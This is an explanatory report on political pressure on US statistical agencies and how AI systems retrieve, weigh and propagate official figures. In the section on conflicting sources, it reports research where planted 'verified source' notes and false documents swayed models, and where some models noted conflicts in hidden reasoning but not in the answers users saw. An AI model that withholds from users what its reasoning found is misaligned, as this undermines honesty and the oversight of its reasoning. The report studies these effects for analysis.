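| Withholding the series | Fixed release dates for principal indicators | Dropping a smaller series and blaming the budget |
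| Replacing or pressuring staff | Press reports, inquiries by Congress | Caution among those who stay |

Some of these checks have weakened. The administration disbanded the outside committees that advised BLS and the Commerce Department's agencies on methods. In July 2025 it replaced the career chief statistician with a political appointee. Agencies that have lost a fifth of their staff also have fewer people to notice a problem. An executive order can also change the wording of a survey question, as happened in October 2026 when the Census Bureau's business survey replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

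### Does the 2025 verdict still hold?

On 31 July 2025, the day before McEntarfer's dismissal, the American Statistical Association wrote that it had "not seen any meddling" by the executive branch in data or published estimates. But it reported one likely case of political influence, in which the Agriculture Department delayed a forecast of a larger farm trade deficit.

Tax records have since supported that verdict for the payroll figures. The tax count for March 2026 covers the first seven months after the dismissal, and the preliminary comparison found the survey only 79,000 jobs too high. Inventing jobs on a large scale would have produced a bigger gap, unless the survey had also missed a similar number of real ones. BLS has also continued to publish bad news, including November's loss of 6,000 jobs. Mutikani reported in August that there was no evidence of data manipulation. The evidence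 for prices and unemployment is thinner because there is no tax count to check them against, but nothing points to tampering there either.

On 18 August 2026 the Census Bureau published *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*, which matched voter records against citizenship records and estimated that about 24,000 noncitizens had voted. The bureau based the work on its library of government records, which it describes as the most comprehensive in the executive branch. Trump said the result proved that he had won the 2020 election.

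The document names no authors and gives no margins of error, though the bureau's work normally includes both. Oversight Democrats (2026), the minority on a House committee, wrote that the document also lacks a full list of its data sources, and that the voter file from a private supplier had no Social Security numbers, according to the supplier's president. Matching people without these numbers produces mistakes, which matter here because the estimate is so small. About 158 million people voted in 2020, so misclassifying 15 voters in every 100,000 would be enough to produce about 24,000 false cases.

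Critics of the document came from different political camps. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) wrote that the bureau had never before studied whether individual voters were eligible. The American Statistical Association (2026) called on the bureau to withdraw the document and stop the work, citing a 1954 law that restricts the bureau's data to statistical purposes. According to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, the team behind the document has ties to a think tank that officials from Trump's first term founded. The Commerce Department removed a ban on altering findings for political purposes from its scientific integrity policy the next day. It did not answer NPR's questions and has given no public reason for the change.

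Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, draws the most sweeping conclusion in *The Government Report That Made Me Stop Trusting Our Statistical Agencies* (2026). He had long told people they could trust the data, and he no longer does. His reaction is understandable but broader than the evidence. By his own account, the bureau's career staff did not do the analysis, so we can infer little from it about the figures they do produce.

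The 2025 verdict therefore still holds for the main economic indicators, but no longer for everything a statistical agency publishes. The document on voting appeared openly under the bureau's name, and none of the safeguards against quiet falsification applied to it. The next outside check on the payroll figures, the tax count for March 2027, will be the first to cover months under Matsumoto.

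## What would wrong official figures do to decisions made with AI?

A wrong official figure can reach a decision when an AI assistant quotes it, when a forecasting model builds on it, or when a formula applies it without anyone checking it. Researchers have tested how often assistants find the right official figure, and how language models respond to a document that contradicts what they learned in training. The effects on forecasts and payments can so far only be calculated, because the best-documented falsifications, such as Argentina's, mostly happened before these systems existed.

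### How assistants get official figures

An assistant can answer a question about unemployment from memory, search the web, or query an agency's database through a direct connection.

A language model's memory gives only a rough picture of official figures. In *Total Recall?* (2025), the Federal Reserve Board economists Crane, Karra and Soto asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, for past US figures on GDP growth, inflation, industrial production and unemployment, without letting it look anything up. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The averages followed recessions and recoveries quite well but missed much of the quarter-to-quarter movement. They were more accurate for consumer prices, which change smoothly, than for GDP. They were less accurate for the distant past and for the months just before the training data ended, probably because people had not yet written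 much about those months. Decisions often depend on the latest change, which the model remembered worst.

Web search finds newer figures, but not always the right ones. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a June 2025 test in which two data scientists asked a range of chatbots and search tools for Britain's quarterly GDP growth in 1973. The Office for National Statistics puts growth in the first quarter at 4.9 percent. Google's Gemini got all four quarters right, but the summary on Google's search page gave 9.6 percent for the first. Microsoft's Copilot was wrong on the first try and right on the second. Some of the confusion arose because the statistics office had revised two of the quarters but still had pages online with the old numbers, so a tool could copy an official figure and still give the wrong answer.

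The International Monetary Fund ran a similar test on its own data in *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026). The testers asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates in the seven largest rich economies from 2018 to 2025, taken from the fund's latest *World Economic Outlook*. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), 34 percent of the answers were right when the testers repeated the request within one conversation, and 17 percent when they started a new conversation each time. When they loaded the publication itself, accuracy fell to 14 percent. The wrong numbers were plausible, so a reader who sees 1.9 percent growth where the true figure is 1.4 has no reason to check it.

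Connecting the model directly to an agency's database avoids much of this. The usual standard is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. A small program gives the model a list of tools with descriptions, such as one that fetches county health data. The model picks a tool and fills in the measure, place and year. The program then sends an ordinary query to the database and returns the value.

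In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues connected AI models to two US government datasets, one on local health and one on federal spending, and tested the connections in the summer of 2025. Without a connection, the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini found 2 percent of the health figures and none of the spending figures. Many errors came from dates, since the 2024 edition of the health data describes 2022. ChatGPT could read the data, answering correctly nearly every time the researchers pasted in the database's reply. In another test, with Claude Sonnet 4, the connections raised accuracy from 18 to 95 percent.

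The connections had one bad side effect, on a few questions that the spending tools did not cover. The model had often declined to answer these without a connection, but with one it sometimes used an unsuitable tool and confidently returned a wrong number. A user would find that error harder to spot than a refusal.

Statistical offices are adopting the approach. The offices of India and Mexico and the OECD presented their connections in spring 2026, according to *MCP Servers for Statistics, Poverty Prediction and Data Quality* (2026). Barry Johnson and Williams report in *AI Threats to Official Statistics* that the US Census Bureau has begun building its own.

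Newer models can also write code to query a database. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions about Eurostat data and ran each one three times under four sets of conditions. The second column counts answers that matched the official one in every respect, including unit and layout.

| What the model received | Exactly right | Wrong, among programs that ran |
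|---|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 28% | 65% |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes | 51% | 33% |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 77% | 23% |
| Also up to three attempts, without error messages | 77% | 21% |

The description of the codes nearly eliminated mistakes in selecting the group, indicator or period. Extra attempts helped as much without error messages as with them. A program that fetches unemployment for the wrong age group doesn't crash, so it produces no error message. In the two best set-ups, about 70 percent of the remaining errors were in the layout or the unit, such as giving percent instead of percentage points.

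*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, covering more than 2,000 tables from the Dutch statistical office. No model got more than 16 percent of answers fully right, even when given the correct tables. That score is too harsh, because in 17 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the model and language, the query returned exactly the right values in a different arrangement. But the tables are also easy to misread. "Green energy" includes biomass in one table and excludes it in another, and the office changed its method for electricity prices in 2023. A model that misses a note about such a difference will compare two figures that measure different things.

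People who get official figures from AI often don't see the notes and warnings published with them. Johnson and Williams find that chatbots often leave out margins of error and explanations of who a figure covers. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) adds that AI systems have no built-in way of detecting that an office has revised or withdrawn a number. It cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles thirty times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. Journals and statistical offices mark withdrawn work differently, so the study is only an analogy, but it is relevant to cases like Argentina, where the warning about the 2007–2015 figures is in a separate note.

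### What a model does when sources disagree

Better connections to agency databases will probably fix most retrieval errors. After that, an answer will be only as accurate as the agency's data, and the remaining safeguard will be whether the model flags a figure that other evidence contradicts.

Language models generally give official sources more weight. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of tables that disagreed about invented people, places and products. The models favoured tables attributed to a government, then those attributed to newspapers, then those attributed to private individuals and social media users. Repetition overturned this order. When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models moved towards it and away from the government's. Naming two social media users above a single table had much less effect, so repeating the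 text mattered more than the number of sources.

An official figure carries the government's name, and hundreds of news sites usually copy it within minutes. A private estimate that contradicts it will normally appear in fewer places.

A source's label can also lead a model to change a correct answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a one-line note in which a "verified source" gave a wrong answer. The note changed between 45 and 88 percent of the correct answers in every model except Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more authoritative the note sounded, the more answers changed. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern, with models objecting less to a false statement from a textbook than to one from a friend.

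*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a falsified statistic. The researchers took 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that five recent models could reliably answer, and generated realistic documents that argued for a wrong answer to each. In a multiple-choice version, the models mostly followed the false document, and only about a third of answers mentioned a conflict. Some models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, noted the conflict more often in their hidden reasoning than in the answer the user saw.

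A document's plausibility made the largest difference to whether the models flagged it. On realistic tasks such as drafting a leaflet, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A government that wanted to mislead would publish a plausible number, the kind the models usually missed.

These experiments used settled facts, which a model can check against its training. A new inflation rate is harder to check because nobody has seen it before. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) recommends that, for facts that change over time, a system give a weight of at least 0.9 to the supplied document being right, since the model's memory is usually what is out of date. This is sensible when the data are accurate, but it also means that a well-designed assistant will accept a false new figure almost every time.

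### Forecasts that share an error

People often average several forecasts because independent errors cancel out. An error in the data that all the forecasts use does not cancel. If each of *n* forecasts has an independent error with a typical size of 1 percentage point, and all share a data error with a typical size of 0.5 points, then

typical error of the average = √(0.5² + 1² ÷ n)

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error | Error that their spread suggests |
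|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | unknown |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 |

Adding models never brings the typical error below 0.5. It also makes the forecasts look more certain than they should, because the shared error moves them all together and so doesn't affect their spread. With ten forecasts, a 95 percent range calculated from the spread would contain the true value only about 70 percent of the time, and with 100, only about 30 percent.

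This could happen without dishonesty. Every program that used the overstated payroll figures for the year to March 2025 as historical data started from the same error, whether it was a simple formula or a model with hundreds of millions of parameters.

Adding a forecast from separate data reduces the error much more than adding another from the same data. Suppose someone adds an eleventh forecast that has its own error of 1 point but not the error the ten have in common, and gives it about a quarter of the weight. The typical error falls to 0.51. To do as well with the original data, they would need to add 98 forecasts to the ten.

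### Scores that reward the official line

A forecaster scored against official figures has to predict what the agency will publish. In a case like Argentina's, true inflation might be 25 percent while the published figure is 10 percent. The forecaster might be asked whether inflation will be above 15 percent and graded by Brier score, where lower is better.

| Forecast that inflation is above 15% | Score against the published figure | Score against true inflation |
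|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The better-informed forecaster gets a terrible score. The same result follows from the general formula. If *q* is the chance that the published figure will be above 15, a forecaster who answers *f* can expect a penalty of

q × (1 − f)² + (1 − q) × f²

which is smallest when f = q. Nothing about true inflation enters the formula. An economist who is sure that prices are rising by 25 percent, but sees only a 2 percent chance that the government will admit to more than 15, should answer 0.02.

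Developers can use such scores to train language models by rewarding their answers to forecasting questions that have already been settled. Training on figures like Argentina's would push the model towards the official number. This does little harm as long as users understand that the model is forecasting the published figure. But a pension fund or an aid agency could be misled if it asks the same model how fast the cost of living is rising and gets the official 10 percent.

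Such training might not erase what the model knows about actual prices. A language model also learns from news reports and economists' criticism, so if a user asked for both the official rate and the true one, it might give 10 percent for the first and something near 25 for the second. How well a model would keep the two apart is uncertain. But a model's good record of forecasting official figures is no evidence that the figures are true, since an invented series that moves smoothly could even be easier to forecast than an honestly measured one.

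### Rules that apply a figure automatically

Many public payments follow a formula that takes an official figure as input, and no official reviews the figure before the money goes out.

**Pensions.** Each January, US Social Security raises pensions by the increase in a version of the consumer price index from one July-to-September quarter to the next. BLS recalled staff during the 2025 shutdown to publish September's index because Social Security needed it for this calculation. BLS never published October's index, but the calculation doesn't use that month.

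Small errors add up if they repeat, because each increase is a percentage of the previous pension. Suppose prices rise 3 percent a year but the index rises only 2.5 percent. After five years, a pension of $2,000 a month should reach about $2,319 but will reach only $2,263, which is $56 a month less. An error that the agency corrects within a year does less damage, because the next increase brings the pension back to the correct level, but the pensioner does not get back the money lost in between.

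**Grants to states.** The federal government pays a share of each state's costs for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For most patients the share is

1 − 0.45 × (state income per person ÷ national income per person)²

within fixed limits. The Bureau of Economic Analysis supplies the income figures. A state whose income per person is 90 percent of the national average gets 63.6 percent of its costs. If the bureau overstates the state's income by 1 percent, the share falls to 62.8 percent. On costs of $10 billion, that is a loss of about $73 million a year. The formula averages three years of income, so an error in one year's figure costs about a third as much but does so three times. The bureau's tight budget makes such errors more likely.

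**Interest rates.** The economist John Taylor proposed a rule in 1993 that many central banks still consult:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is running above or below its normal capacity. Inflation counts one and a half times in total, so an error in measured inflation produces an error one and a half times as large in the rule's rate. Missing US rent data lowered measured inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 points from October 2025 to March 2026, which would make the rule's rate 0.15 to 0.3 points too low. The Federal Reserve usually moves its rate in steps of 0.25 points. If official figures put inflation at 10 percent when it was really 25 percent, and there was no output gap, the rule would set a rate of 16 percent instead of 38.5 percent. A central bank that followed it would be lending at 9 points below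 the true inflation rate.

Central bankers treat such rules as advice and can overrule them, but this protects against a bad figure only if someone uses that judgment. Errors passed through these formulas long before language models existed, but AI adds to the number of decisions that work this way. A company that lets a software agent set rents or wages from the latest price index has in effect written an indexing rule, and it may have nobody whose job is to question the index.

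### Models that central banks and agencies already use

Central banks have begun to use machine learning alongside their older models. In 2023, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes of the European Central Bank described a model for forecasting euro-area inflation called a quantile regression forest. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts past months into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether energy prices rose by more than a certain amount. The model bases its forecast on the inflation that followed the past months grouped with the present one. Its middle forecasts moved closely with the judgment-based forecasts of the bank's staff.

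A random forest can only forecast values within the range of inflation rates in its training data. If a government had never published a rate above 11 percent, a forest trained on its figures could not forecast 12 percent, whatever happened to wages or the exchange rate. A linear model could extend the trend past 11 percent.

The local health data in Mendoza and colleagues' test also come from a model. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention interviews adults across the country, estimates how common a condition is in each population group, and applies those rates to census counts of who lives in each county or neighbourhood. Suppose a county has 10,000 adults, and diabetes affects 25 percent of the 2,000 older adults and 6 percent of the rest. The estimate is 980 cases. If the population figures wrongly show only 1,600 older adults in the same total, the estimate falls to 904, although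 nobody's health has changed. An AI assistant that retrieved the data correctly would still report 904.

The Census Bureau uses language models to turn people's descriptions of their work into standard industry and occupation codes. In 2012, software coded about 30 percent of cases and clerks did the rest. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) reports that the new models have cut the cases sent to clerks by about 500,000 a year. Lynda Laughlin, the official in charge, said the bureau has to know where the errors concentrate and how they affect published figures. If a new coding model moved 3 percent of programmers into another occupation, a researcher studying AI's effect on jobs could mistake the change for job losses.

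### Would a model with many sources spot a false one?

These dangers may be exaggerated. A government can alter its price index but not the prices on every supermarket's website, so a model that draws on many sources might detect the discrepancy and give the official index less weight.

People have detected false figures by comparing sources. Online prices exposed Argentina's index, and tax receipts exposed Chinese local growth figures. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) presents a measure of how far Chinese local governments manipulate GDP, and checks it against two places where investigators later documented falsification. The measure rose by about 2.5 percentage points on average in Liaoning province after 2010, and it also rose in the city of Zhenjiang while officials there were inflating figures. These results are encouraging, but the researchers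 knew which cases to look at, and two cases are little evidence of how often the measure would raise a false alarm.

Whether a model would do the same depends on what its designers allow for. Suppose that official inflation figures, when honest, are accurate to within 0.2 points, and that estimates from other evidence, such as wages and online prices, are accurate to within 3 points. The standard way of combining them weights each by one over its squared error, which gives the official figure 99.6 percent of the weight. If the official figure is 10 percent and the other evidence points to 25 percent, the combined estimate is 10.07 percent. A model that learned the official figure's reliability from honest years would therefore give almost no weight to the conflicting evidence.

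The designers could instead build the possibility of a false figure into the model. Suppose the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsification and allows a false figure to be off by up to 30 points in either direction. A gap of 15 points would then raise the chance of falsification to about 97 percent. A gap of 3 points would lower it to about 1 in 4,800, because ordinary errors in the other evidence could easily produce a gap that small. The model would therefore detect falsification on the scale of Argentina's but miss a government that understated inflation by 3 points.

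The experiments with language models support the same conclusion, since the models in Luo and colleagues' tests mostly caught the crude documents but missed the subtle ones. The experiments are less reassuring about large errors in figures with an official label, because Kumar and Chopra found that the label alone changed many correct answers. Direct data connections could weaken the safeguard further, because an assistant that searches the web may find a critical news story along with the number, while one that queries an agency's database gets only the number.

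None of these language-model experiments used an official series, so we can only infer how an assistant would treat a falsified one. A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving a model Argentina's published inflation figures for 2007 to 2015 under an invented country's name, together with the actual figures for wages, the exchange rate and online prices. The country's name has to be invented because a current model has been trained on accounts of the scandal and would recognise the case without using the numbers.

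## Can private data or AI replace official surveys?

The economist Alberto Cavallo showed that Argentina's official price index was false by collecting prices independently of the government. Payroll firms, job sites and AI companies now hold much larger datasets and update them faster than any survey. Whether these datasets could replace official surveys depends on whom they leave out and how the companies check their own figures.

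### The case for replacing surveys

ADP, a US company that runs payrolls for other employers, has the strongest claim to replace an official survey. It pays more than 26 million workers at over 500,000 employers, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in *How representative is ADP employment data?* That is about one in five private-sector workers, and roughly as many as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) covers in its whole sample of private employers. BLS has to persuade those employers to respond, and only about two in five still do, whereas ADP already has the records. ADP can also count jobs every week, and it kept publishing during the 2025 government shutdown.

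ADP also covers small firms better. Employers with fewer than 50 workers account for 44 percent of private jobs, 32 percent of the jobs in ADP's records and under 3 percent of those in the BLS sample. BLS gives the small firms in its sample large weights to compensate, but its estimate for them still depends on few responses.

In the first half of 2025, BLS lowered its job estimates by 488,000, while ADP's upward and downward revisions nearly cancelled out, for a net change of 2,000. After the revisions, the two counts of job growth were only 14,000 apart. Brynjolfsson helps produce the ADP report, so he has an interest in this comparison, and six months is a short test. Still, users want early figures that don't need large corrections.

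The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* makes a longer comparison, covering 2022 to 2025, and also includes two companies that estimate job growth from online sources. Revelio Labs collects data from job boards and company websites, and LinkUp collects job adverts from employers' own sites.

| Monthly private job growth, 2022–2025 | ADP | Revelio | LinkUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with BLS | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
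| Months within 25% of the BLS figure | 46% | 23% | about 30% |
| Months within 10% of the BLS figure | 17% | 4% | about 10% |

All three followed the general trend, but none could replace the BLS figure in a given month. Some of the disagreement is BLS's own error, since its margin of error can be larger than the month's change in jobs. But that doesn't explain the gap in April 2020, when BLS recorded a loss of 19.6 million jobs and ADP's series shows a loss of only 6.1 million. A likely reason is that ADP counts everyone still on a company's payroll, and many employers kept workers on the payroll that spring without paying them.

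Small errors can also build up over the years. Intuit, which sells accounting software, publishes monthly job growth at firms with one to nine employees. The Richmond Fed added up those monthly changes from 2015 and compared the result with a yearly Census Bureau count. The two agreed until 2017. By 2023, Intuit's series was off by about 680,000 jobs, or 4.8 percent of all jobs at such firms, a drift that nobody could have measured without the official count.

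### How ADP uses the official count

ADP's customers are larger than the average employer, and manufacturers make up 9 percent of its payroll accounts, compared with 3.5 percent of US worksites. ADP corrects for these differences with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, the count from tax records that BLS uses for its own benchmark revision.

ADP corrects for its mix of customers by sorting its payroll accounts by industry, state and size and weighting each group to match the official count. It also lowers its customers' growth rates to fit the official record, because companies that pay someone else to run their payroll tend to be more successful than those that don't.

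Suppose ADP's customers among small restaurants in Ohio employ 20,000 people, and the tax count shows 100,000 jobs in all such restaurants, so each ADP job counts as five. If employment at those customers grows 0.5 percent in a month, the raw estimate is 500 new jobs. But if past tax counts show that ADP's customers usually grow 0.2 points a month faster than such restaurants overall, the corrected growth is 0.3 percent, or 300 jobs. ADP's actual procedure is more elaborate, but it also relies on the tax counts.

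The growth correction matters at national scale. The tax count covers about 131 million private jobs, so an uncorrected bias of 0.05 percentage points a month would add about 66,000 false jobs every month, nearly as many as the average monthly gain BLS reported for the year to October 2026.

ADP realigns its figures every year. In September 2025 a preliminary alignment changed its estimates for August and September, as ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, explained in *Jobs and data*. If the tax count stopped, ADP's weights and growth corrections would go out of date, and its errors could build up as Intuit's did.

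So ADP's data could replace the monthly employer survey more easily than they could replace the tax count. But a government that kept the tax count and dropped the survey would still lose a lot of information. Payroll companies mostly don't cover government jobs, and they have no records of people without a job, so they can't produce an unemployment rate.

A private company can also stop supplying its data. For several years ADP gave the Federal Reserve more detailed payroll data than it published, and Fed staff used them to build a weekly jobs measure. Fed governor Christopher Waller cited this measure in a speech on 28 August 2025, and ADP then ended the arrangement, according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ADP that the Fed's chair had reportedly asked urgently for the decision to be reversed. ADP gave no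 public reason, but Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) suggests that someone at ADP worried about the company's relations with clients.

The loss came just before the shutdown, when the Fed most needed a substitute for the BLS figures. ADP began publishing a public weekly estimate that October, but it still decides what to release. Like other firms that publish such data, it earns its money from other business and has no duty to continue publishing.

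### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Private data have been most useful for a question the US household survey is too small to answer well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They converted job titles into occupations and sorted these into five groups by the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues.

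They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers who started in the exposed jobs, there were 89 at the end instead of the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace, a shortfall of 19 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the decline came from firms hiring fewer young people, and dismissals rose little, if at all.

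The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent decline, and a later version reported 16 percent. Those figures came from a regression that removed shocks affecting whole firms, so they aren't comparable with the 19 percent. On the new, simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

One remaining doubt is whether AI caused the gap. Lightcast and Revelio sell data on job adverts and careers, and studies using each company's data have found that exposed jobs began to decline before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. One of these studies, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), used Revelio's worker profiles. The ADP data show the same early decline. Compared with 2018–2019, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 or so points of that loss only reversed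 the pandemic boom. The later 17 took their relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, which is harder to explain as a return to normal.

Education is a bigger problem. Exposed jobs mostly go to graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, their estimate fell from 18 percent to 9 percent. In a second sample it fell from 19 to 6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. It's hard to say whether the higher or lower estimates are right. If AI is best at what people learn in college, the control removes part of AI's effect. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the lower estimates are closer to the truth.

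The second doubt is whether ADP's customers resemble other employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. The table shows how much more slowly young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed.

| Gap, percentage points | ADP | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
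| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 |

ADP's records and the official survey agree closely on white-collar industries but disagree completely on education, health and government. In the economy as a whole, the official gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The survey has its own problem, because its 2024 weights changed when the Census Bureau revised how it estimates immigration. Without weights, the official gap is 4.7 points, still about a third of ADP's. Young people may also have found AI-exposed jobs at new or very small firms, which are rare in ADP's records. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that it's unclear how far their results apply to the wider economy.

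Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the finding in public data. They used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come from the unemployment insurance filings, to compare employment in the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest for people aged 22 to 24. They then subtracted the same comparison for people aged 35 to 44. On this measure, young workers' employment had fallen about 16 percent by the end of 2025. The household survey showed a fall of about 12 percent, but this shrank to 2 percent, which could easily be due to chance, when Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

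They also ran the comparison for earlier downturns and found relative declines of about 15 percent around the 2001 recession and about 18 percent around the 2008–2009 recession, long before generative AI. Exposed industries also cut older workers in those recessions, but this time older workers' employment in those industries held up. That fits a cause that mainly affects beginners, but it doesn't show that the cause is AI.

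Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI has probably fallen, since tax-based government records show the decline too. It is still unclear how large the decline is nationally and how much of it AI caused. The payroll data gave a much earlier warning. The Stanford team published figures for June 2026 that August, while Meng and Chen's tax-based data in November still ended in 2025. But economists have needed official data to find out whether the warning applied beyond ADP's customers. The Commerce Department's order on privacy methods could make some of the indicators in those data less detailed.

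Outsiders can't repeat the Stanford analysis because ADP's records are confidential, whereas the household survey's answers are published. ADP can also review the paper to protect its data, and it gives money to the Stanford lab. None of this makes the results wrong, and the team publishes monthly summary figures.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies have the most direct evidence of how people use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts Claude conversations by job task. According to Goldschlag, its first edition found that software development and writing made up about half of Claude use, and that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of occupations. OpenAI has published a similar analysis of ChatGPT, and Microsoft has used conversations with its assistant to score how well AI suits each occupation.

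These indexes describe what people do with AI, while exposure scores describe what AI could do. Claude also sorts the conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Using this distinction, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment had fallen most in occupations where people hand tasks over. This detail would be hard to get from a survey, since few people could say accurately how many of their last fifty requests were of each kind.

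An AI company has records of only its own users, so it can't estimate how widely people use AI. It mostly infers users' occupations from their tasks, so a student's programming homework may count towards software development. It also has no record of what happened next, such as whether a user's employer hired fewer people.

The published figures are often shares of all conversations, which can mislead. If a company's conversations double from 100 million to 200 million and those about programming rise from 40 million to 70 million, programming's share falls from 40 to 35 percent, even though programming conversations have grown by 75 percent.

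The indexes also change in ways that users of the data don't control. Anthropic's edition of March 2025 covered only its consumer app, and later editions added requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. This is the same kind of break as the Census Bureau's change of question in November 2025. Anthropic's change made little difference to the Stanford result on handing tasks over, but the result on working with AI went from slightly positive to slightly negative for young workers, though neither figure was statistically significant.

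### Language models as respondents

Another idea is to have a language model answer the questions. A researcher gives the model a survey question, the permitted answers and a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse with a degree and two children, and it predicts what that person would say. Survey companies already sell panels of these artificial respondents, which are cheap and produce no refusals.

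In *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?*, Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026) used the 2022 China Family Panel Studies, a large household survey, to test how well a model could predict four facts about each person's job: the hours worked, and whether the person used a computer, used a foreign language or managed others. The model received other parts of the person's record but not the answer it had to predict, and the researchers compared its predictions with people's actual answers.

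The predictions were good for whole occupations; most accountants, for example, use computers. Predicting differences between people in the same occupation was harder. There, the average correlation between prediction and answer was about 0.26 when the model had a detailed record, and about 0.10 when it had only the person's occupation and basic demographics. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions explained about 7 percent of the variation within occupations in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

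Jiang and colleagues then asked whether a researcher using the predictions would reach the same conclusions about job satisfaction. The predictions reproduced 12 of the 14 links that the real answers showed across occupations, and 6 of the 10 within occupations. In 48 comparisons, they never produced a significant result in the wrong direction, but they missed many real links and made most others look weaker.

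Such a test is easy to get wrong. In the paper's first version, the model answered several questions in one request, and information the researchers had meant to hide for one question was still visible under another. This may have made the model look more accurate, so they reran everything with separate requests and a different model.

The result with little information matters most for official surveys. When a household refuses to take part, a statistical agency usually knows the address and perhaps a few facts from other records, which is closer to the thin description than to the detailed one. An unemployment survey also asks what a person did last week. A model can estimate how often people of a certain age and occupation are out of work, but it has no information about whether a particular person lost a job last week.

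Filling in individual missing answers for people who did respond is a more modest task. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) tested this on a survey of 946 Florida residents after Hurricane Milton in 2024. They hid blocks of answers given by 189 respondents and compared a language model with three standard statistical methods. When the gaps were most realistic, the model's typical error was 1.439 points on the answer scale, about 4 percent lower than the best standard method's 1.496.

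On average the model's predictions were only slightly too low, because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The model underestimated answers from people with several disadvantages, such as a low income combined with a disability, and an agency that checked only the overall average would have missed this.

### Correcting predictions with real answers

Researchers can use biased predictions safely if they also have real answers with which to measure the bias. The method, called prediction-powered inference, calculates:

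estimate = average prediction for a large group + average of (real answer − prediction) among people who answered

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 10,000 people uses AI at work, and the predictions average 42 percent. The researchers also survey 500 people from the same population and find that the model's predictions for them are 5 points too high on average. The corrected estimate is 42 − 5 = 37 percent. The correction would work even if the model were 20 points too high, because the researchers use the 500 survey answers to measure the error.

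The precision of the estimate depends mostly on those 500 answers. If the model explains a share *R²* of the differences between people, the real answers only have to account for the remainder. This makes the survey as precise as one with about *n* ÷ (1 − *R²*) respondents. With 500 real answers and 10,000 predictions, the numbers are:

| Share of differences the model explains | Equivalent number of real answers | Standard error, points |
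|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2.16 |
| 10% | 552 | 2.05 |
| 20% | 617 | 1.94 |
| 40% | 806 | 1.70 |

Using a million predictions instead of 10,000 would hardly change these figures. To match a survey of 5,000 people with 500 real answers, the model's predictions would have to account for about 95 percent of the differences between people.

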